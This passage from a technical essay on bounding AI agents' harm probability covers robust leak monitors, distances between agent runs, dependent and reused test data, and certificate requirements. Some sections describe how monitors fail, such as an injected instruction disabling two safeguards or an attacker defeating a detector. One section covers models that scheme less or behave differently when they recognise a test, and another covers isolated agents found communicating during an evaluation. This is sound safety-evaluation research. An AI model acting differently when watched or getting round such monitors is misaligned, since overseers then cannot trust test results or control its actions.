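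$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272.$$

If a policy blocks any action with a leak probability of 0.3 or more, a monitor that assumes independence would allow the message, and the robust monitor would block it.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose an agent applies the same redaction tool twice, and each pass fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, both passes fail with probability 0.01, but if the tool misses the same data each time, the probability is still 0.1. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation for redundant components and state independence as a condition.

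Finding the exact worst case is a linear program with one unknown for each combination of facts, so its size doubles with every added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They arrange these in a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues, which turns the problem into a semidefinite program. Every joint distribution gives such a matrix, so the result is never below the exact worst case, but it can be above it because some of these matrices match no joint distribution.

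The program can also use known relationships, such as two errors being positively correlated or independent. Mixing distributions in which two errors are independent usually gives one in which they are not. Requiring independence therefore makes the set non-convex when the individual probabilities are known only as ranges, and the program replaces the requirement with looser linear conditions.

The experiments used recorded agent runs from the Intercode and ATBench benchmarks. For each run, the monitor was supposed to block the final action if the exact worst-case probability exceeded a limit, which is 0.2 in the table. Precision is the share of blocked runs that were over the limit, and recall is the share of runs over the limit that the monitor blocked.

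| Method | Precision, Intercode | Recall, Intercode | Precision, ATBench | Recall, ATBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semidefinite program | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Praline, an earlier robust method | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simulation assuming independence | 1.000 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.884 |
| Yes-or-no threshold on each fact | 0.986 | 0.716 | 1.000 | 0.835 |

The semidefinite program took 0.2 seconds on average for Intercode and 0.3 seconds for ATBench, while Praline took 1.0 and 7.2 seconds. On a third benchmark, which covers leaks in cryptographic software, the semidefinite program was slower, taking 1.9 seconds compared with 0.3 for Praline.

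These results show that the approximation is fast and tight on small problems, but not how many real leaks the monitor would prevent. The researchers generated the input probabilities at random and scored the methods against the exact worst case rather than observed violations. Perfect recall follows from the proof that the program never underestimates that worst case, so precision is the more informative result. They also left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact answer required too much computation.

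Assuming independence can be the more cautious choice. In another test, the researchers declared all the input files positively correlated and all the redactions independent. At the limit of 0.2, the simulation's precision fell to 0.606, while the semidefinite program's was 0.982. A group of files is less likely to include at least one confidential file when the files tend to be confidential together than when they are independent, so the simulation blocked too many safe actions by ignoring the correlation.

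The robust bound can become uninformative over long runs. If an agent combines 100 files that each have a 0.01 probability of being confidential, the upper probability that at least one is confidential is 1. The probability would be 0.63 if the files were independent and 0.01 if they were perfectly correlated. The monitor has to block the action unless someone can justify an assumption about how the files are related.

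The individual probabilities also need evidence. Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend testing each tool and using an exact binomial upper limit on its failure rate. If a redaction tool failed in 10 of 100 tests, the 95% upper limit is about 0.16, and the leak bound in the example rises from 0.3 to 0.36. They also assume that an attacker cannot change these failure rates. That is a strong assumption for an agent that reads web pages and email, because an attacker may write text to defeat the detector.

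### Distances between runs of a language agent

The policy monitor's ambiguity set fixes probabilities, so it needs no distance between runs. A Wasserstein bound relies on such a distance, so its usefulness for a language agent depends on whether short distances correspond to changes that are easy to make.

Embedding distance is the obvious candidate, but it can place harmful and harmless texts close together. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar lists. Harm can depend on a single word, as when an instruction to delete everything in the test folder becomes one to delete everything in the root folder. If an embedding places these two instructions close together, the harmless one has a small margin, and a valid bound has to use that margin. Suppose every safe run in the test record had a harmful neighbour at a distance of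 0.05. At a radius of 0.01, 200 safe runs could then become harms in the worst case, raising the upper probability from 0.016 to 0.202.

A tester can check an embedding by making the smallest possible edits that turn safe prompts into harmful ones, then measuring the embedding distance between each original and its edited version. If the distances are short, the embedding is a poor basis for a bound. Long distances are less conclusive, since the search may miss closer harmful prompts. A high average correlation between distance and harm is not enough to validate the embedding, since the worst case depends on the nearest harmful points.

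Prompts also leave out much of what determines harm. Whether it is harmful to forward the latest report to a client depends on what the report contains, so two runs with identical prompts can have very different outcomes. The distance therefore has to cover whole runs, including files, permissions and tool responses.

Describing runs by events instead of text can make this manageable. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a monitor that converts an agent's raw inputs and outputs into formal events. A developer could then define a run's margin as the number of further safeguards that would have to fail before harm occurred. Suppose the test record had 950 runs with two working safeguards, 48 with one, and 2 harmful runs. A radius of 0.01 would allow an average of one additional safeguard failure per 100 runs. Ten of the 48 runs could then become harmful, so the upper probability of harm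 would be 0.012. At a radius of 0.1, it would be 0.076.

This radius is easier to discuss than a distance between embeddings, because we may be able to learn from logs how often safeguards fail. But the count is misleading if one cause can disable both safeguards. If a single injected instruction could do so, those 950 runs would have a margin of 1, and the upper probability at a radius of 0.1 would rise to 0.102. Events also leave out differences in content, so two emails may count as the same event even if one contains a threat.

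For some harms, nobody can write down the unsafe set at all. People can recognize manipulative advice without having a formula for it. A classifier's score then looks like a natural replacement for the margin, but a run far below the threshold may still be harmful if the classifier is wrong. For a score $s$ and a threshold $t$,

$$Q(H) \le Q(s \ge t) + Q(H \text{ and } s < t).$$

A Wasserstein set on scores can bound the first term but not the second. If people review 1,000 test runs and find no harmful run below the threshold, the 95% binomial upper limit on the second term is 0.003 for the test distribution. The second term could be much larger in deployment, particularly if users learn what the classifier misses.

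Contamination and total variation sets don't require a distance between individual runs. If the verdicts on the runs are reliable, these sets are easier to defend for a language agent than a precise calculation based on a distance that doesn't reflect differences in harm.

### The case for operations research

Operations research develops methods for making decisions under constraints, such as how to schedule deliveries or manage stock. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that AI systems need more of these methods as they gain autonomy. When a system only gives advice, optimization can solve individual problems for it. When the system acts with some independence, optimization can supply constraints and risk limits. For highly autonomous systems, they want operations researchers to design the whole framework in which agents work, including monitoring, fallback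 procedures and the division of authority between agents and people.

Their argument rests on the difference between plausible outputs and feasible decisions. A delivery plan that exceeds a truck's capacity is unusable, however sensible it sounds. A model trained to imitate good plans may still violate such constraints, particularly in rare conditions. They also point out that actions affect later options, so a system's decisions must remain feasible throughout a task. These are good reasons to check an agent's proposed actions against explicit limits, but such checks don't help with harms for which nobody can state a limit.

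Dai and colleagues propose two technical foundations. The first is flow-based generation, in which a model draws a random starting point and transforms it with a deterministic equation. Developers can replay the transformation and build some constraints into it. But the outputs are still random because the starting point is, and replaying a harmful run does not make it less likely. Dai and colleagues present flow-based models as a design pattern and do not claim that these models perform better.

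The second foundation is testing decisions against the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. This directly fits the calculations for the test record and would give developers specific scenarios to examine. A flow-based model could generate those scenarios by moving test cases towards higher losses.

The paper describes itself as conceptual and design-oriented, so it should count as a research agenda, not as evidence that the architecture works. It cites a laboratory study in which AI agents managed a simulated supply chain at lower cost than human teams, which is evidence that agents can perform well in a controlled setting. It also cites a recall of Waymo's self-driving cars over software that could cause them to pass stopped school buses, which is evidence that rare failures matter. Neither example compares a system that uses the proposed design with one that doesn't.

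A generated stress test also gives only a lower bound on the upper probability of harm, because the radius may contain a worse distribution than any the generator finds. Suppose a generator for the test record, with a radius of 0.01, found only the eight near misses. The resulting harm probability would be 0.010, although the exact worst case is 0.016. A developer who wants a guarantee needs the dual formula or another proven upper bound, but can use the generated scenarios to see which failures to fix first.

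## Checking a claimed bound

Suppose a reviewer receives a certificate for the system in the test record that reads "harm probability at most 1.6%, 95% confidence, Wasserstein radius 0.01". The 95% doesn't apply to the 1.6%, which is the worst case within 0.01 of the record when the record is treated as exact. Allowing for both sampling error at 95% confidence and a shift of 0.01 gave 2.4%. The 1.6% would be a valid bound for the test conditions alone, where the binomial bound is 0.63%, but the certificate would then not cover any shift.

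A reviewer with the list of margins can find this error in a few minutes. The corrected 2.4% still depends on how the developer ran the tests, chose the system and did the computation, and those take longer to check.

### Dependent runs

Testers often build 1,000 runs from far fewer ideas. They might write 100 task templates and run ten variants of each, and a system that mishandles one variant will probably mishandle others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, corrects for this with the design effect from survey statistics. If groups have $m$ runs each and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs in the same group, the effective sample size is

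$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, 1,000 runs in groups of $m = 10$ are equivalent to about 526 independent runs, and in groups of 25 to about 294. If $\rho = 1$, each group counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out. Unequal weights have a similar effect, and *Don't Look Back in Anger* also expresses it as an effective sample size. If a developer gives 500 recent runs three times the weight of 500 older ones, the effective sample size is 800.

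The formula is an approximation for variances, and Kaur advises against putting its result into an exact binomial bound. For 1,000 harmless runs with $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, doing so gives a bound of 0.0057. Modelling the groups directly with a beta-binomial distribution gives 0.0043, and wrongly assuming independence gives 0.0030. Clustered standard errors can also fail. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that explicitly modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

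All these corrections need $\rho$, which is hard to estimate from a record with only two harms. The reviewer can at least check whether both harms fell in the same group of ten runs. If runs were independent, this would happen only 0.9% of the time, so it is strong evidence of dependence, though finding the harms in different groups is only weak evidence of independence.

Treating each group's average as one observation is safer, because the Chernoff bound then requires independence only between groups. With 100 groups, this raises the 2.4% in the corrected certificate to 5.7%.

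Runs can also influence one another when the test was designed to prevent it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation. Network logs, shared caches, persistent memory and automatic retries can reveal such links. If every agent could reach every other, the whole test can defensibly be counted only as one draw. Kaur applies the same rule to a red-team campaign in which an expert bases each probe on the last response. A hundred such probes count as one trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different operator or seed.

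If runs form a sequence, as when an agent keeps its memory between them, a model of how they depend on each other can replace the assumption that they are independent. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (Li, Sutter and Kuhn, 2021) gives guarantees for samples from a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before. To use these guarantees, the reviewer must check whether a manageable number of states can capture what the agent remembers.

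The unit of counting must also be the same throughout. Kaur cites Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that led to harm, but not the harm rate per response, which is what matters to users.

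### Reused data

A system chosen because it did well in a test will usually do worse in the next one. Kuhn and colleagues trace one name for this effect, the optimizer's curse, to Smith and Winkler. In the earlier example of 20 versions, each has a true harm probability of 0.005 and so causes five harms per 1,000 runs on average. The version with the fewest harms in the test shows about 1.4 on average, but its expected number in 1,000 fresh runs is five.

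A Wasserstein set that contains the true distribution protects against this, by the coverage theorem. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) states this guarantee for all admissible loss functions. But each version of a model can have its own distribution of margins, and a set around one version's record does not cover the others. The protection also disappears if the developer shrinks the radius after seeing the bound. A radius calibrated for one event, such as the likelihood radius of 0.00135, does not provide this protection.

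Checking the bound therefore includes checking how the radius was chosen. The simulations in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) distinguish three radii: the one selected by cross-validation, the one with the lowest test loss, and the smallest at which the bound held in at least 95% of trials. Only the last is chosen by whether the bound holds. Finding it took 100 independent trials from a known distribution, which a developer with one record cannot repeat. For a radius predicted from past problems, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* derives a split-conformal correction. The developer sets some past problems aside, measures how far the predicted radii fell short on them, and enlarges new radii accordingly. The corrected radius is valid for new problems that resemble the ones set aside.

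A developer can also reuse the data by letting the results decide when to stop testing. Suppose the developer checks the 95% binomial upper bound on the harm probability after every run and stops as soon as it falls to 1%. That happens after 299 runs with no harms, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. If the true harm probability is just above 1%, a test with any one of these run counts fixed in advance would wrongly give a bound of 1% or less at most 5% of the time. But a developer who checks after every run has an 11% chance of stopping at one of the four points, and that chance keeps growing if testing continues.

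*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that allows repeated checks. The method can be described as a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the harm probability is below $u$. Each harmless run multiplies the capital by $1+\lambda u$ and each harmful run by $1+\lambda u-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is the stake. If the true probability is $u$ or more, the capital does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer may check after every run and stop when the capital reaches 20.

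For $u = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$, this takes 302 harmless runs, three more than the fixed-sample bound, but a single harm removes 99% of the capital. With $\lambda = 1/2$, it takes 601 runs, but a harm only halves the capital. Li and colleagues average over stakes to avoid having to pick one.

They use the method to bound the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure the testers haven't seen. On records of real coding agents, their bound was tighter than one based on the Good-Turing estimator, even when the Good-Turing bound included no correction for repeated checks. Because known failures can recur, a bound on new kinds of failure can serve as a bound on harm only if the developer's fixes work and don't create failures of their own.

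If a developer used the data to choose the version, the radius or the harm threshold and did not correct for that choice, recomputing the bound from a fresh sample on a frozen system fixes the problem. Each sample is fresh for only one use, so a developer who patches the system after a bad result needs new runs for the next bound.

### Systems that behave differently under test

Even independent, fresh runs can mislead if the system behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) define this gap as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in contexts that resemble deployment. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, which is below the limit of 10%. If tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%. They also prove that an average over both kinds of context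 cannot reveal the gap. For example, a system that always shows a behaviour in tests and never in use has the same average as one that shows it half the time in both.

Vishwarupe and colleagues cite interpretability work at Anthropic that found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Suppose a system recognises a share $s$ of otherwise typical tests, causes no harm in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Its harm rate in deployment is then the rate observed in tests divided by $1-s$. The test record's rate of 0.002 would become 0.0027 if $s = 0.26$, and 0.2 if $s = 0.99$.

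The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that 21 of 140 changes in framing had a significant effect on a harm benchmark, with compliance rising by up to 30 percentage points. It also concluded that no single awareness score reliably predicts safety in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

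A model's silence about being tested is not reassuring either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in deployment traffic, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A Wasserstein radius does not cover this gap, because it limits how far the conditions of a run can move, and here nearly identical conditions lead to different behaviour. The best evidence is a matched comparison, in which testers present each task once in test form and once in a form taken from real use. Harm is usually too rare to compare, since detecting a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4% with 80% power takes about 9,200 runs in each form. Testers can instead compare how often margins of 1.0 or less occur. These make up 5% of the test record, and detecting a doubling of that share would take about 340 runs in each form.

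If the reviewer cannot rule out a large gap, giving no figure may be the sound response. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### When the decision changes the distribution

People adapt to a system once they can use it. A decision-dependent ambiguity set $\mathcal{A}(x)$ allows for this by changing with the decision:

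$$\min_x \; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}(x)} E_Q[\ell(x,Z)].$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (Luo and Mehrotra, 2018) shows how to reformulate problems in which the ambiguity set $\mathcal{A}(x)$ depends on the decision $x$, for moment, Wasserstein and φ-divergence sets, among others. The bound for a deployed decision $x$ is valid if $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains the distribution that results from deploying $x$.

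Consider the caution setting $b$ again, which adds $b$ to every margin. At a fixed radius of 0.01 and a 1% limit, the developer needed $b = 0.6$. Now suppose users respond to caution with harder tasks, which can move the distribution by up to $\kappa b$, so the radius becomes $0.01 + \kappa b$. The ten smallest margins must then satisfy

$$4 + 10b \ge 1{,}000\,(0.01+\kappa b).$$

The developer needs $b = 1.0$ when $\kappa = 0.004$. When $\kappa$ is $0.01$ or more, no amount of caution is enough, because the possible response grows at least as fast as the protection.

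The result now depends on $\kappa$, which can't be estimated from the original record. Two records gathered at different settings would provide an estimate, but even two records of 1,000 runs from the same distribution differ by about 0.010 on average. If the settings differ by 1, that noise is as large as the value of $\kappa$ at which caution stops working. Writing the radius as a function of the decision doesn't by itself produce a guarantee. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) bases its guarantees on the usual coverage condition.

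Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, study KL sets around a model of how people respond to each decision. They acknowledge that the radius is hard to choose without extra information and suggest two ways to get it. The developer can list the responses to guard against and use their largest divergence from the model as the radius, or collect a small sample from the new environment. In one experiment, loan applicants alter their data to suit a credit model, and the list consists of different strengths of that reaction. The bound does not cover an unlisted reaction that falls outside the resulting radius.

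Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, instead rebuild the set from new data after each deployment. If the distribution changes only gradually with the decision and the loss is well behaved, repeated retraining converges to a stable point, a decision that is optimal for the distribution it produces. That decision may not be the best overall, because another might produce a safer distribution, and its probability of harm may still be unacceptable.

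Decision-dependent sets work when someone can defend a limit on the response to the decision. Otherwise, the developer can release the system in stages, treat each stage's runs as a new record, and expand the release only when the bound from that record is low enough.

### Lower and upper bounds in computation

The reported worst case may not be the real one. The probability of harm under any distribution in the ambiguity set is a lower bound on the upper probability of harm, and the dual formula gives an upper bound at any $\lambda \ge 0$. If a lower bound and an upper bound are equal, they equal the upper probability. The table applies this check to the test record at $\theta = 0.01$.

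| Calculation | Result | What it proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the eight near misses into harm | 0.010 | upper probability is at least 0.010 |
| Also move six runs at 1.0 | 0.016 | upper probability is at least 0.016 |
| Dual formula with λ = 2 | 0.022 | upper probability is at most 0.022 |
| Dual formula with λ = 1 | 0.016 | upper probability is at most 0.016 |
| Dual formula with λ = 1 and overestimated margins | 0.012 | nothing |

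In the last row, a search around the eight near misses found no harm closer than 1.0, but the true distance was 0.5. So a reviewer who sees the word "dual" should ask how the developer bounded the margins or, for other losses, the maximum over outcomes inside the formula.

Generated stress tests give only a lower bound. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, train a neural network to move cases towards higher losses. Their algorithm provably approaches a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, but a worse distribution may exist elsewhere. The theory assumes a smooth loss, so it does not cover the harm indicator, and it does not address sampling error. Generated cases that lie within the radius and exceed the certificate's limit refute the certificate, but cases that fall short of the limit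 don't confirm it. The Markov chain method's algorithm also finds only a stationary point of the worst-case problem, so the same caution applies.

Checking an upper bound can be easy. The reviewer needs one value of $\lambda$ and valid lower bounds on the margins for a Wasserstein certificate, and only one value of $\alpha$ for a KL certificate. At $r = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a bound of 0.0113 for the test record, just above the exact value of 0.0111, and the reviewer can confirm this in a spreadsheet.

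### From one run to many

If runs are independent and each has a 1.6% chance of harm, the most the bound allows, at least one harm is more likely than not after 44 runs. Over 10,000 runs, the bound allows an average of 160 harms.

To keep the probability of any harm in 10,000 runs below 1%, the developer can use the sum rule, also called the union bound. Each run may then have a harm probability of at most

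$$\frac{0.01}{10{,}000} = 0.000001.$$

The union bound holds no matter how the runs depend on one another. Assuming independence would raise the limit per run by only half a per cent.

Showing with 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most one in a million takes $\log(20)/0.000001$, or about three million, independent runs without harm. If one harm occurs, it takes about 4.7 million runs. These counts assume no shift, and a contamination fraction of one in a million would by itself account for the entire limit. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the most a benchmark could feasibly include. If all of them were harmless, the bound would be 0.00003 per run, or 30% over 10,000 runs. The same evidence would support a 1% limit for a first stage of about 330 runs.

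Kaur therefore argues that the rarest harms need other evidence, or a test that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones. If a campaign that elicits harm from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones elicits none from the system being tested, that result is far more informative than hundreds of ordinary prompts. It changes the odds that the system is unsafe, but it does not give a harm rate that a reviewer could multiply by 10,000.

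The 95% confidence level applies once to the whole deployment. All 10,000 runs rely on the same bound, so if the record is unrepresentative by chance, the bound may be too low for all of them. The bound must also hold for runs that take place together, and tests of one copy at a time do not include the conditions that thousands of copies create for one another. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) lists the collective behaviour of interacting agents among the reasons deployment differs from past data.

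### What a certificate must state

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None described the dependence between trials. Dai and colleagues recommend reporting nominal and robust results together and calibrating the size of the set on past periods of stress. A reviewer can reasonably reject a certificate that omits any of the following:

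- **Harm:** the unsafe set, who or what labelled the runs, and how often the labels are wrong.
- **Sample:** what counts as one draw, the number of independent draws, the number of harms, and how runs were grouped.
- **Ambiguity set:** the nominal distribution, the type of set, the radius, and the ground distance or order of the divergence.
- **Evidence for the radius:** how much covers sampling error, how much covers shift, and why the shift should stay within it.
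- **Use of the data:** how many versions the developer tried, when testing stopped, and which choices came after seeing the results.
- **Response:** how behaviour compared in test-like and realistic conditions, and which reactions by users the set allows.
- **Computation:** the observed harm rate, the upper bound with a dual solution that others can check, and the worst distribution found.
- **Scope:** the number of runs covered, the limit for all of them together, and the changes to the system or its use that would require a new certificate.
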